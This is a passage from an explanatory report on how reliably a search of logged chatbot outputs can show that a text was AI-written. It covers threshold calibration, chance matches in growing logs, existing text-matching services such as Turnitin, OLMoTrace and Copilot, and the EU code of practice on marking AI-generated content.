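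In all these detection rates, a text counts as detected if any stored output exceeds the threshold. In the store of 9,000, a rewritten answer from GPT2-XL counts as detected even if the closest match is OPT-13B's answer to the same question. Krishna and colleagues do not report how often the top match was the true source. In the instructions published with their code, they recommend reporting only the share of texts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

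*WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a study of watermarking, measured similarity in meaning with BERTScore, adjusted so that unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. Paraphrases averaged 0.63 against their originals, while pairs of texts that one model wrote for the same prompt averaged 0.13. This gives some reason to expect that a search can match a paraphrase to its source when the store holds few other answers to the same prompt. But a search returns the highest-scoring text, and among thousands of answers to a popular question, the closest could be far more similar to the paraphrase than the average one is.

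In *LMLineage*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment showing that the number of candidates can mislead a search. They traced sentences in AI answers to one of three sources: the user's request, a web page or the model's own knowledge. A typical web page had 1,000 to 6,000 sentences, while a request had two or three. When the software compared each answer sentence with every source sentence, it named the right type of source 49.7% of the time, averaged over three models. When it first picked the best passage from each document and compared only those, accuracy rose to 72.5%.

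Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to chance matches. The best of several thousand web sentences will often score higher than the best of three sentences from the request, even if the request is the real source. In a log that holds one true source, a common idea may have a million other chances to produce the top match. The test covered only 63 to 70 sentences per model, and the researchers scored them against labels they had made for another model's answers. The two methods also differ in how they choose passages, so the number of candidates may not explain the whole gap.

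Edits to a text can also hide which AI wrote it without hiding that an AI wrote it. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tried to identify which generator had produced passages about financial risk. Accuracy was 98.7% on the original passages, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style. Accuracy in distinguishing generated passages from human ones remained almost perfect throughout. Armstrong did not search a log, but the result suggests that a high detection rate does not prove that a search can identify the source.

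Ghosal and colleagues write that repeated rewriting also weakens log searches, but that it is unclear whether the rewritten texts in those tests kept their original meaning.

### Searching for a human original instead

A more recent method searches human writing rather than a log. *SearchLLM* (Nguyen-Son, Dao and Zettsu, 2026) aims to detect text that a person wrote and an AI then paraphrased. The software searches the web or Wikipedia for a possible original and matches it with the query text sentence by sentence. It keeps pairs with a similarity above 0.86. If these cover more than half the sentences and their average similarity exceeds 0.99, the software concludes that a person wrote the text. A close match therefore counts as evidence of human writing, not of AI writing as it would in a log search.

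If the match is less close, the software uses a language model to paraphrase the possible original. If the paraphrase is more similar to the query text than the original was, by at least 0.01, the software classifies the query text as AI-written. Otherwise, it uses an ordinary detector. This second step compares two explanations of the text, whereas a plain log search relies on a single similarity score.

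Nguyen-Son and colleagues tested the search on Wikipedia passages that GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, a detector called Binoculars scored 0.639 alone and 0.907 with the search added. In a separate test on GPT-4 texts cut to ten words, the combination scored 0.897. This result is compatible with the 50-token minimum, because the measure averages over all possible thresholds instead of fixing the false positive rate at 1%, and Binoculars contributed to the score.

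The human passages in these tests came from Wikipedia, so the search could often find them almost word for word. The nurse's newsletter has no original on the web, but thousands of pages give similar advice. The software might mistake one of these pages for her source and find that an AI's paraphrase of it is slightly closer to her wording. It would then report that an AI had written her advice. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to test the software on writing by people who covered common ideas without copying anyone.

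## How to set the threshold for a match

The threshold determines how many people are falsely accused. Krishna and colleagues set theirs so that it flagged 1% of human answers to the questions their models had answered. A provider with a live log can use the same method, but it needs enough suitable human texts and must set a new threshold whenever the log has grown substantially.

### From human texts to a threshold

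Calibration takes six steps:

1. Choose a tolerable rate of false accusation. If students write 100,000 essays without AI, a rate of 1% means about 1,000 false flags, and a rate of one in 10,000 means about 10.
2. Collect comparison texts that people certainly wrote without AI, on the same topics and of about the same length as the texts that users will submit.
3. Search the whole log for each comparison text.
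4. Record the highest similarity score that each one gets.
5. Set the threshold so that no more than the tolerable share of comparison texts scores above it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 as the log grows.

The scores from step 4 form the null distribution, which shows how high texts score when nobody has copied anything. Scores for single pairs of texts are a poor substitute because a search compares each text with many outputs. In the data of Schaeffer and colleagues, only 0.05% of pairs of answers to different questions scored above 0.8, but at that rate, a text compared with a million outputs on other subjects would exceed 0.8 about 500 times on average.

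Conformal prediction is a version of step 5 with a mathematical guarantee. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) applies it to AI detectors. With *m* comparison texts and a tolerable false positive rate *α*, the provider ranks the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (1 − *α*)(*m* + 1), rounded up. With 999 texts and a rate of 1%, that is the 990th score, which leaves nine above it. A new human text from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and exceeding the threshold.

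The provider can also report how unusual a score is, instead of a bare yes or no. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, use the standard formula

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of comparison texts that score at least as high}}{m+1}$$

and flag a text if *p* is no higher than *α*. This *p* is the chance that a comparable human text would score so high. It is not the chance that the writer is innocent, which also depends on the base rate.

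The guarantee requires the new text to be exchangeable with the comparison texts, meaning that nobody could tell from the scores alone which text is new. Teachers can unintentionally break this condition by submitting only essays that sound like a chatbot. The innocent essays among them will probably be more generic than the comparison texts, so the search will flag more than 1% of them.

Krishna and colleagues tested the basic method, a threshold on the highest score, on a store of model outputs. It seems to be the only method that has been tested this way. The refinements below come from gene-sequence search, machine translation, and AI detectors that examine a text on its own. How well they would work on such a store is unknown.

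### How the comparison texts change the answer

Suppose the nurse's newsletter, with its advice about bedtimes and screens, scores 0.90. The provider first compares this with the scores of 9,999 old texts on all subjects, of which 19 reach 0.90. The formula gives 20/10,000, or 0.2%, so the match looks convincing. The provider then uses 999 old texts that give advice on sleep, and 399 of them reach 0.90. This raises *p* to 40%, so the score is ordinary for texts of this kind.

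*DUPE* (2024) reports that pairs of human essays from a collection of student papers had an average similarity of 0.28. An essay and a GPT text written for the same task averaged 0.63, even though the prompt did not include the essay's content. Someone who knew only the first figure might take 0.63 as a sign of copying. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar gap between models' answers, where even different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

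The provider should choose comparison texts that address the same question as the query text, without selecting for the same answer. For passage B, about a tool library with sliding fees, old proposals for neighbourhood schemes would be suitable. If hardly any of them score as high as B, the score is informative. Keeping only proposals for tool libraries with sliding fees would hide how rare that idea is, and the match is informative only if the idea is rare.

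A threshold that is right on average can be badly wrong for one kind of text. Janga and Zhan used a mixture of Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of 50-token human excerpts. One detector then flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia excerpts and 0.8% of the news excerpts.

The right threshold also depends on text length. When Janga and Zhan applied thresholds from 200-token excerpts to 10-token ones, the AI-text detector Binoculars flagged 29.4% of human texts, while a simpler detector flagged 1.0%. Short texts could also raise or lower match scores, so a provider would have to measure the effect on its own search.

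### Human texts from before chatbots

A reliable date is the simplest proof that a human wrote a text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used old web pages to measure how often AI detectors flag human writing. Their sample included 1.77 million English-language pages from 30 snapshots of the web from 2019 to 2021, and they counted every flag as a false positive. They had set the thresholds to flag 1% of human texts in standard test collections, but their main detector flagged 4.5% of the old pages written only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

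Some of those pages could in theory have contained text from early language models. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged. This is good evidence that the main detector's flags were errors.

The same pages could be used to calibrate a log search, though they don't fully represent new writing. A model may have memorised an old page during training and later reproduced it for a user. Matching that page to the log would still be a false attribution, but a newsletter from last week was not in the training data, so old pages may overstate the risk for new texts. They could also understate it. If people have picked up ideas and phrases from chatbots, their unaided writing now resembles the log more than old pages do. Old pages also don't cover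 recent topics, such as an essay question about last month's election.

Recent texts are riskier to use because some may contain AI output. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. Even slight contamination ruins a strict threshold. If 1% of 30,000 supposedly human texts were copies from the log, those 300 copies would rank at the top. A threshold that let only three texts through would then fall among the copies' scores, and the search would miss most copying.

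*A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier cut-off, 1 January 2019, before the public could use the language model GPT-2. Detectors also wrongly flagged many of the Reddit and YouTube comments in that study, and they flagged liberal political comments more often than conservative ones. A provider could likewise use texts of known date to learn which writers its search tends to flag wrongly.

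### How many texts it takes

A provider that finds no false match in 30,000 independent human texts can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below one in 10,000, by the rule of 3/*n*.

A provider needs fewer texts to set a threshold than to certify it. The conformal method needs only 99 texts for a rate of 1%, but it guarantees that rate only on average over all the samples the provider might have drawn. In simulations by Janga and Zhan with 100 comparison texts and a target of 1%, the actual rate usually fell between 0.02% and 3.71%. With 2,000 texts, the range narrowed to 0.64% to 1.37%.

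| Tolerable rate | Fewest texts that can set a threshold | Texts with no false match that certify it | The same for 20 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 300,000 | 6 million |

Showing with 95% confidence that the false match rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 texts if there are no false matches, about 47,000 if there is one, and about 63,000 if there are two. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 old pages, an observed rate of about one in 10,000, but the 95% upper limit is about one in 3,200.

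Even that limit assumes the pages are independent. Visokay and colleagues found that their main detector's false positives clustered on particular websites, perhaps because the detector reacted to page templates. If 30,000 pages came from 3,000 sites, and all the pages on a site passed or failed together, they would count as only 3,000 texts, and the limit would be one in 1,000.

The last column of the table shows the drawback of giving each topic its own threshold. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that reads an outline of a text and estimates whether an AI supplied its ideas. They reserved about 80,000 human documents, in eight formats, for setting thresholds. If none of these documents produced an error, the overall error rate would be below about one in 27,000. But if the documents were split evenly among the formats, the rate for each format could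 only be shown to be below about one in 3,300.

Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) show in *NormDetect* how strict a check by category can be. They ran detectors on 7,521 human texts from eight categories, such as news and recipes, and required the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate to be at most 1% in every category. The detector RADAR wrongly flagged only two texts, but both were among the 521 reviews, so the upper limit for reviews was 1.2% and RADAR failed. The two errors may have been bad luck, and only testing more reviews could show whether they were.

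For many topics, a provider will not find enough old texts. Visokay and colleagues had this problem with languages. More than half of their non-English pages were in languages that none of their test collections covered, so they used one threshold for all of them. If a provider pools topics this way, most of the errors will probably be on generic topics.

### Caps on false accusations

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution set a policy cap, the rate of false accusations it will tolerate, before it compares detectors. It can then adjust each detector's threshold to meet the cap and see how much AI writing each one misses. This makes detectors comparable even though a score of 0.9 means something different for each one.

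The test used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels and résumés, and matching passages by four AI models. The table gives the share of AI passages that three commercial detectors missed, from the easiest model to the hardest.

| Cap on false positives | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% to 2.1% | 7.5% to 51.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.8% to 23.0% | 100% |
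| 1% | 0.05% to 0.3% | 0.4% to 13.7% | 0.2% to 2.9% |

GPTZero goes from missing every AI passage to missing almost none because its scores bunch together. It flagged 0.71% of the human passages, about 14, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those 14 apparently had the highest possible score, so any threshold high enough to leave them unflagged also left every AI passage unflagged.

A log search could have the same problem. Suppose one comparison text in 5,000 is a prayer or a standard legal notice that some user has also had the model recite. These texts score 1.0, so no threshold that still catches exact copies can bring the false match rate down to one in 10,000. The provider would first have to identify and exclude recited texts.

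The sample is also too small to test the strictest cap, 0.01%. One error in 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap, and this was Pangram's measured rate under it. Even with no errors, the upper confidence limit on the rate would be about 0.15%. The results for the 0.5% and 1% caps are more informative, though Jabarian and Imas appear to have adjusted and tested the thresholds on the same passages, which favours the detectors.

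### Raising the threshold as the log grows

Biologists have long had to judge matches in growing databases. When they search for a gene or protein sequence, the program scores each alignment by adding points for letters that agree and subtracting points for letters that differ. It then estimates how many alignments would score at least *S* by chance:

$$E=K\,m\,n\,e^{-\lambda S}$$

Here *m* is the length of the query sequence, *n* is the total length of the database, and *K* and *λ* are constants that depend on the scoring system. The probability of at least one chance hit is 1 − *e*^(−*E*). This is practically the same as the earlier formula for chance matches in a log, with *E* in place of *N* × *p*.

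Solving for the score gives the threshold that keeps *E* at a chosen level:

$$S=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{K\,m\,n}{E}$$

The score required for a match rises with the logarithm of the database's size. Each doubling adds (ln 2)/*λ* to the required score, whether the database grows from one million entries to two million or from one billion to two billion.

Suppose that 0.80 is the right threshold for a log of 15 million outputs, and that raising the threshold by 0.02 halves the number of chance matches. The threshold must then rise by 0.02 each time the log doubles in size. After ten doublings, the log holds about 15 billion outputs, which ChatGPT would write in about five days at its 2025 rate. The threshold is then 1.0, so the search can flag only exact copies. If a rise of 0.01 halved the matches, the threshold would be 0.90 instead. A provider could measure how large a rise is needed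 by counting how many comparison texts score above each of several thresholds.

Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, which limits how far its threshold can rise. Alignment scores have no fixed maximum because longer matches can score higher, but a short query limits how high they can go. BM25 scores behave similarly. In the earlier example, a verbatim copy of passage A scored 14 and one of passage B scored 32.2, so raising the threshold would exclude passage A, the generic one, first.

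Biologists can also update an old result without a new search. *Estimating statistical significance of local protein profile-profile alignments* uses the rule that, for a given score, *E* grows in proportion to the size of the database. A match with an *E* of 0.01 in a log of 10 billion outputs would have an *E* of 0.09 in a log of 90 billion. *iBLAST* describes software that corrects *E* automatically as new sequences arrive. This method works if new entries resemble the old ones, so it would fail if a thousand students asked a chatbot the same essay question in one evening.

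The formula's assumptions fit text poorly. *A BLAST from the past* explains that BLAST, the standard protein search program, calculates *E* as if the query and the database were random sequences. *Detecting high-scoring local alignments in pangenome graphs* adds that the formula holds only for very high scores, and that researchers must find *λ* by sampling and simulation. A provider that used one *K* and one *λ* for all subjects would repeat the error of averaging *p* over all texts. It would expect too few chance matches for passage A and too many for passage B.

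### Correcting for crowded parts of the log

Another correction looks at the log around the match. Some embeddings are close to a great many others, so they keep turning up as nearest neighbours whatever the search is for. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) introduced a correction for this called cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS. Applied to a query text *q* and a stored output *y*, it would be

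$$\text{CSLS}(q,y)=2\cos(q,y)-r(q)-r(y)$$

where *r*(*q*) is the average similarity between the query text and its nearest stored outputs. In translation, *r*(*y*) is the average similarity between a word and its nearest neighbours in the other language. For a log search, the natural counterpart is the average similarity between the stored output and the nearest human comparison texts. The score is high when the two texts are much closer to each other than either is to its other neighbours.

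The table applies the formula to invented similarities.

| Case | Similarity to the match | *r*(*q*) | *r*(*y*) | CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A, generic advice | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Passage B, specific scheme | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Exact copy of generic advice | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Passage B, after ten drafts in one chat | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

Passage A scores higher than passage B on plain similarity but lower after the correction. With a threshold of 0.3, the search would flag passage B but not the nurse's passage.

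The drawback, shown in the third row, is that the provider also clears someone who pastes generic advice straight from the chatbot, because the advice has so many near neighbours. This is reasonable for a sentence or two, but the provider should check longer texts separately for exact wording.

The last row shows a flaw. If a user asks for ten drafts of passage B, the log will contain near copies of it, so the true source will not stand out. The provider could avoid this by counting each conversation once, however many drafts it contains.

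Results in other fields are mixed. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* reports that CSLS significantly improved word-translation accuracy. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) still uses it, with the usual ten neighbours, to compare sentences in different languages. But *ADELT* (2023), which translates code between deep learning frameworks, compared CSLS with plain cosine similarity and did not adopt it. None of these comparisons measured false accusations. A provider that used CSLS would still have to calibrate a threshold for the corrected score.

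### Answering "cannot tell"

On some topics, no threshold separates copies from coincidences. *CrisisFake* (2026) reports tests of AI detectors on messages about disasters. At its original threshold, one detector caught 39.0% of AI texts and flagged 37.8% of human ones. A stricter threshold, chosen using separate texts, reduced these figures to 10.4% and 6.7%. The scores differed so little between AI and human texts that changing the threshold reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other.

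A log search may have trouble distinguishing copies of generic advice from independent texts. Suppose 90% of reworded copies of sleep advice score above 0.90, but so do 40% of independent texts on sleep. The likelihood ratio is then 2.25, so a match would raise the probability of copying from a base rate of 10% to only 20%. If the provider raises the threshold until only 1% of the independent texts exceed it, most of the reworded copies will fall below it too. The provider then can't attribute generic text that someone did copy, but a match at the lower threshold was weak evidence anyway.

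In such cases, "no match" is misleading because a teacher may take it as proof that the student worked alone. Janga and Zhan propose that the detector report insufficient evidence instead. For each range of text lengths, they estimate the share of AI texts that the detector catches at its calibrated threshold. If even the upper limit of that estimate is below a chosen minimum, the detector gives no verdict on any text in that range. The rule doesn't use the score of the text being checked, so the guarantee on false positives still holds.

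None of the three detectors tested could reliably catch 80% of AI texts at any length up to 200 tokens while flagging 5% of human texts. With the minimum lowered to 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualified. A provider could likewise set a minimum for each topic. For sleep, for example, it could reword a sample of stored outputs, measure what share the search still catches, and answer "cannot tell" to every query about sleep if that share is too low.

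Abstaining works only if the software can detect texts it cannot classify reliably. Armstrong used conformal prediction to let a classifier name several possible sources for a text when it could not identify just one. After paraphrasing, it named a single wrong source for only 0.3% of texts, because it usually did not pick a single source. But after a rewrite in the style of human financial reports, it named a single wrong source for 41% of texts, and for 86% of those from the worst-affected model. The style rewrites differed too much from the texts used for calibration, and the classifier's confidence stayed high when it should have abstained.

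## What text-matching services in daily use show

Universities, publishers and programmers already use services that search billions of documents for matching text. The people who built these services had to decide how to handle ordinary phrases, and some researchers have measured how often innocent text matches.

### Turnitin's similarity score

Turnitin compares a student's work with web pages, academic publications and other students' papers, and reports what percentage of the text matches. *A comparative study of postgraduate theses in pedagogy and preschool education* gives the size of Turnitin's collection as over 60 billion web pages and 600 million student papers. At 3 billion replies a day, ChatGPT would write as many replies as there are student papers in that collection in about five hours.

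Teachers can filter out some of the ordinary matches. Turnitin's *How exclusion filters refine the Similarity Report* describes filters for bibliographies, quotations and sentences with citations. Another filter hides matches shorter than a chosen length, which is 8 words by default and cannot be set lower. Turnitin recommends it for removing the "noise" of generic phrases. But length is only a rough guide to how common a phrase is, so at the default setting the filter keeps an eight-word cliché and hides a distinctive seven-word phrase.

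Turnitin tells teachers that they cannot establish plagiarism from the similarity score alone. Quotations and references can raise the score, longer assignments tend to score higher, and a student who uses rewriting software may score low. In one of Turnitin's examples, a final draft scores 100% because the student had submitted earlier drafts of the same paper.

Higgins, Lin and Evans measured innocent overlap in *Plagiarism in submitted manuscripts* (2016). They ran iThenticate, Turnitin's service for publishers, on 399 manuscripts sent to a genetics journal, and one of them read the highlighted passages. A manuscript counted as plagiarised if even one sentence shared 80% of its words with an earlier paper. By this standard, 66 were plagiarised. The other 333 were clean but had an average score of 11.5%. The table shows what would happen if the journal flagged every manuscript above a given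 score.

| Cut-off | Clean manuscripts flagged (of 333) | Plagiarised manuscripts flagged (of 66) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 172 | 63 | 27% |
| 15% | 65 | 56 | 46% |
| 20% | 31 | 46 | 60% |
| 25% | 11 | 31 | 74% |
| 32% | 3 | 13 | 81% |
| 39% | 0 | 8 | 100% |

A cut-off of 15% gave the best balance between false flags and missed plagiarism, yet more than half of the manuscripts it flagged were not plagiarised. The journal would need a cut-off of 32% to flag no more than 1% of clean manuscripts, the rate Krishna and colleagues allowed in their log search, and it would then miss 53 of the 66 plagiarised ones. The true number missed could be higher, because the reader checked only passages the software had highlighted.

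Some of the false flags depend on what counts as plagiarism. The score included methods sections, where authors copy most, but the reader did not judge them. When Higgins and colleagues removed the methods, title pages and similar parts, the average score fell to 5.6% for clean manuscripts but stayed near 26% for plagiarised ones.

They also excused sentences in a category they called "How else would you say that?", where technical language leaves little choice of wording. A rule that flagged any six matching words would catch "Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease". *Text-Based Plagiarism in Scientific Publishing* quotes Catriona Fennell of the publisher Elsevier making the same point about gels, a routine laboratory technique that authors can describe in a limited number of ways. These sentences resemble passage A, the nurse's bedtime advice. UTS, an Australian university, tells students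 that a few highlighted words here and there are usually phrases common in their discipline.

### What rewording does to the score

The largest independent comparison, *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues, 2020), covered 15 services and eight languages. It gave Turnitin 4.9 points out of 5 for finding text pasted from Wikipedia, 4.2 for text with words replaced by synonyms, and 2.0 for text paraphrased by hand. *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021) reports a similar decline with automatic rewriting. Turnitin matched 100% of the text in almost all the original Wikipedia passages, but an average of only 31% to 74% after rewriting, depending on the rewriting software. The 2021 study also found false positives from random matches.

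In the comparison of 15 services, false positives spoiled the reports of four, though not Turnitin's. The test had too few original documents to give a reliable error rate. Foltýnek and colleagues attribute many of the false positives to commonly used phrases. They advise companies to stop reporting a single percentage, because institutions misuse it to decide cases.

Filtering out common text can also remove evidence. When the researchers translated documents from another language, the services found almost no matches outside the reference lists. Excluding those lists is sensible because papers written independently may cite the same works, but here it would have hidden almost the only clue to copying.

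### OLMoTrace and improbable phrases

OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer and searches the text that trained the model. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with publicly available training data. For one of these models, the data come to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes five steps:

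1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch cannot continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. For each stretch, multiply together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and keep the stretches with the smallest products. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 stretches.
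3. Retrieve up to 10 documents that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by their BM25 score against the user's prompt and the answer together, and label each one as of high, medium or low relevance.

The second step is a form of rarity weighting. If six words each make up one token in 50, their frequencies multiply to about 6 in 100 billion. If three words each make up one token in 100,000, their frequencies multiply to one in a thousand trillion, so the shorter stretch ranks higher. When Liu and colleagues ranked stretches by length instead, the share of answers whose top document was relevant fell from 64% to 57%.

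But multiplying frequencies treats the words as independent, which makes familiar phrases look rare. The stored reply to the user who was sleeping badly begins "Go to bed at the same time each night". If each of those nine words made up one token in 1,000, the product of their frequencies would be 10⁻²⁷, far smaller than the product for the three rare words, so this standard advice would rank as highly improbable. Liu and colleagues considered using the frequencies of word pairs and triples, which would account for some of the dependence between words but are harder to store.

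They also tried discarding stretches that appeared more than 10 times in the training data. This made the top document relevant more often but the first five documents relevant less often. They dropped the filter because many training documents are duplicates.

In the final version, GPT-4o judged the top document relevant for 63% of 98 answers. In the other 37%, the top document shared an improbable phrase with the answer but was on a different, broader or only loosely related topic. These figures measure relevance to the subject, not how often the model learned a phrase from the document.

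Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that contained the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the search found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase there or from another document, or put it together from ordinary words.

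Small changes can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after the researchers renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on extracts of 7 tokens, but on extracts longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how highly the true source ranks. Longer extracts contained more renamed variables, which broke them into short fragments that many documents share. Extra length therefore made tracing harder in this test, but it helped in Krishna and colleagues' log search, which scored the whole text at once.

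### Copilot and code that everybody quotes

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. To check for copying, it compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters altogether, with an index of every public project on GitHub. Typically, fewer than 1% of suggestions match. According to GitHub's *Preview* of a later feature, users can block suggestions that match at least 150 characters, not counting spaces. The later feature lets users instead allow matches and see where the code appears and its licence.

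GitHub (2021) studied what such matches contain. Nearly 300 employees had received 453,780 Python code suggestions. An automatic filter kept the 473 that shared a sequence of at least 60 "words" with the training code, counting brackets and punctuation marks as words. The researcher then removed near-duplicates, which left 185.

Of those 185, the researcher classified 144 as repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or routine ways of doing a task. The other 41, or 22%, looked like recitation from memory. The classification required judgement, and the company was studying its own product. Still, even with a 60-word minimum, most matches were material that programmers would not regard as copied from anyone.

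The 41 recitations were also of popular code. All of them appeared in at least 10 files, and 35 appeared in more than 100. GitHub concluded that when Copilot quotes, it "mostly quotes code that everybody quotes". GitHub still tells users to test the matching feature by asking for FizzBuzz, a well-known counting exercise, because the usual solution will match public code.

This result complicates the case for rarity weights. A model memorises a passage through repetition in its training data, so the model is *more* likely to be reciting when the passage is common, even though nobody can tell which file it learned from. A weight that favoured rare matches would discount most of these recitations. People can copy a chatbot's answer after seeing it once, so a passage being common doesn't make it more likely that they copied it.

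### What a provider could borrow

A minimum length is the easiest rule to adopt. The table applies two minimum lengths to the invented passages, assuming the log contains the reply about bedtimes and phones, as well as exact copies of passages A and B.

| Query text | Longest run shared with the relevant stored output | 8-word minimum | 150-character minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse's newsletter, against the reply about phones | 3 words ("before you sleep") | No match | No match |
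| Passage A, copied exactly | 10 words, 49 characters | Match | No match |
| Passage B, copied exactly | 28 words, 115 characters | Match | No match |
| Passage B, reworded with drills and ladders | 1 word | No match | No match |

Either rule clears the nurse if she wrote the advice in her own words, but it also misses the reworded copy of passage B. A provider could use a length rule to report shared wording separately, though that would not make matches in meaning any safer.

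Human review is the more important safeguard, and it is harder to apply to searches of stored AI outputs. Higgins and colleagues needed only about a minute to check a clean manuscript and six minutes to check a plagiarised one, because they could read the matching passages. Foltýnek and colleagues want reports to show the two texts side by side, since disciplinary committees use the reports as evidence. If an AI provider returns only a yes or a no to protect other users' conversations, the teacher has no matching text to review.

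A compromise would be to highlight the matching sentences in the student's essay, which the teacher already has, and give the number of stored outputs that match them. A teacher who saw two highlighted lines about bedtimes and a count of 40,000 would know to ignore the result. This would reveal much less than showing the stored text, but someone could still submit guesses about what a stranger had written and see whether they matched, so the provider would have to limit access.

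Outsiders also cannot check a private log, so they depend on the provider for both the match and the estimate of how often such matches occur by chance. By contrast, anyone can search public code or OLMo's training data to see how common a phrase is, and GitHub published its labelled matches so that others could disagree with the labels.

### The European rules in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as AI-generated. The obligations apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Commission's web page on its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gave systems already on the market by then until 2 December to comply with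 the marking requirement, and that grace period has expired. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts wrote the code, and companies can choose whether to sign it. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since assessed the code as adequate for demonstrating compliance.

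Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* must watermark ordinary text, such as a chatbot's reply. They may also use logging, which the code defines as verbatim recording and indexing, or fingerprinting, which stores a condensed description of the content, but neither is sufficient alone. The code limits any log to the model's outputs and creates no general commitment to keep prompts, so a log would not show which ideas came from the user.

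Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 160 English words, needs no watermark because current methods cannot mark it with even basic reliability. Both invented passages are much shorter than that. A provider might want to use a log for these short texts, but Krishna and colleagues found that short paraphrases are also hard to trace in a log.

Measure 2.1 requires signatories to offer a free detection service, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use. Signatories may restrict watermark detection for ordinary text to verified experts, because it can give misleading results. Schools and universities count as experts, so a head teacher might be able to run a check that the nurse could not repeat. The service must also provide, on request, a signed record with a time stamp and a digital fingerprint of the submitted text, which would at least show which text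 the head teacher had checked.

Measure 2.2 makes forensic detection optional. Forensic detectors look for signs of AI writing without relying on a mark, and the code's drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the legal standard.

Under Measure 2.3, signatories must present results clearly and, where technically feasible, state whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark, forensic detection or another technique. This would help a teacher tell a log match from a watermark. A provider may also show how much of a text its system generated and which parts, for example by highlighting sentences in the student's essay. The provider does not have to show the matching output, the number of matches or an error rate.

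Measure 3.2, on reliability, requires signatories to demonstrate low error rates on their own system's content and on other content, and to report how accuracy varies with length, diversity and meaning. The code sets no maximum false positive rate, and signatories can use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Their marking techniques must meet the quality requirements only in combination, so a good watermark could make up for weaknesses in the others.

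The code requires test content to vary in meaning, so regulators have grounds to ask how a detector performs on generic advice. But it does not specifically require tests on human texts that share their ideas with stored outputs. A provider could report a low error rate on novels and news articles, which would be weak evidence of how the detector handles a text like the nurse's newsletter.

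## Why the closest match may not be the source

A search returns the stored output most similar to the query text, even if the true source is somewhere else. The match may be a coincidence, as with the school nurse's advice about bedtimes and screens (passage A). A strict threshold makes coincidence less likely, but texts can be alike for other reasons, and some of those similarities would mislead even a careful reader.

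One reason is that both texts may draw on the same earlier source. Suppose the nurse worked from a health-service leaflet, and the chatbot found the same leaflet online when a stranger asked about sleep. The newsletter and the stored reply might then give the same tips in the same order and repeat some of the leaflet's phrases. A head teacher could rightly rule out coincidence and still be wrong to conclude that the nurse had copied a chatbot. Rarity weights would make this mistake more likely, because any unusual detail in the leaflet could appear in both texts. Passage B, the tool library with sliding fees, carries the same risk if a local newspaper has described the scheme.

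### Human writing in the log

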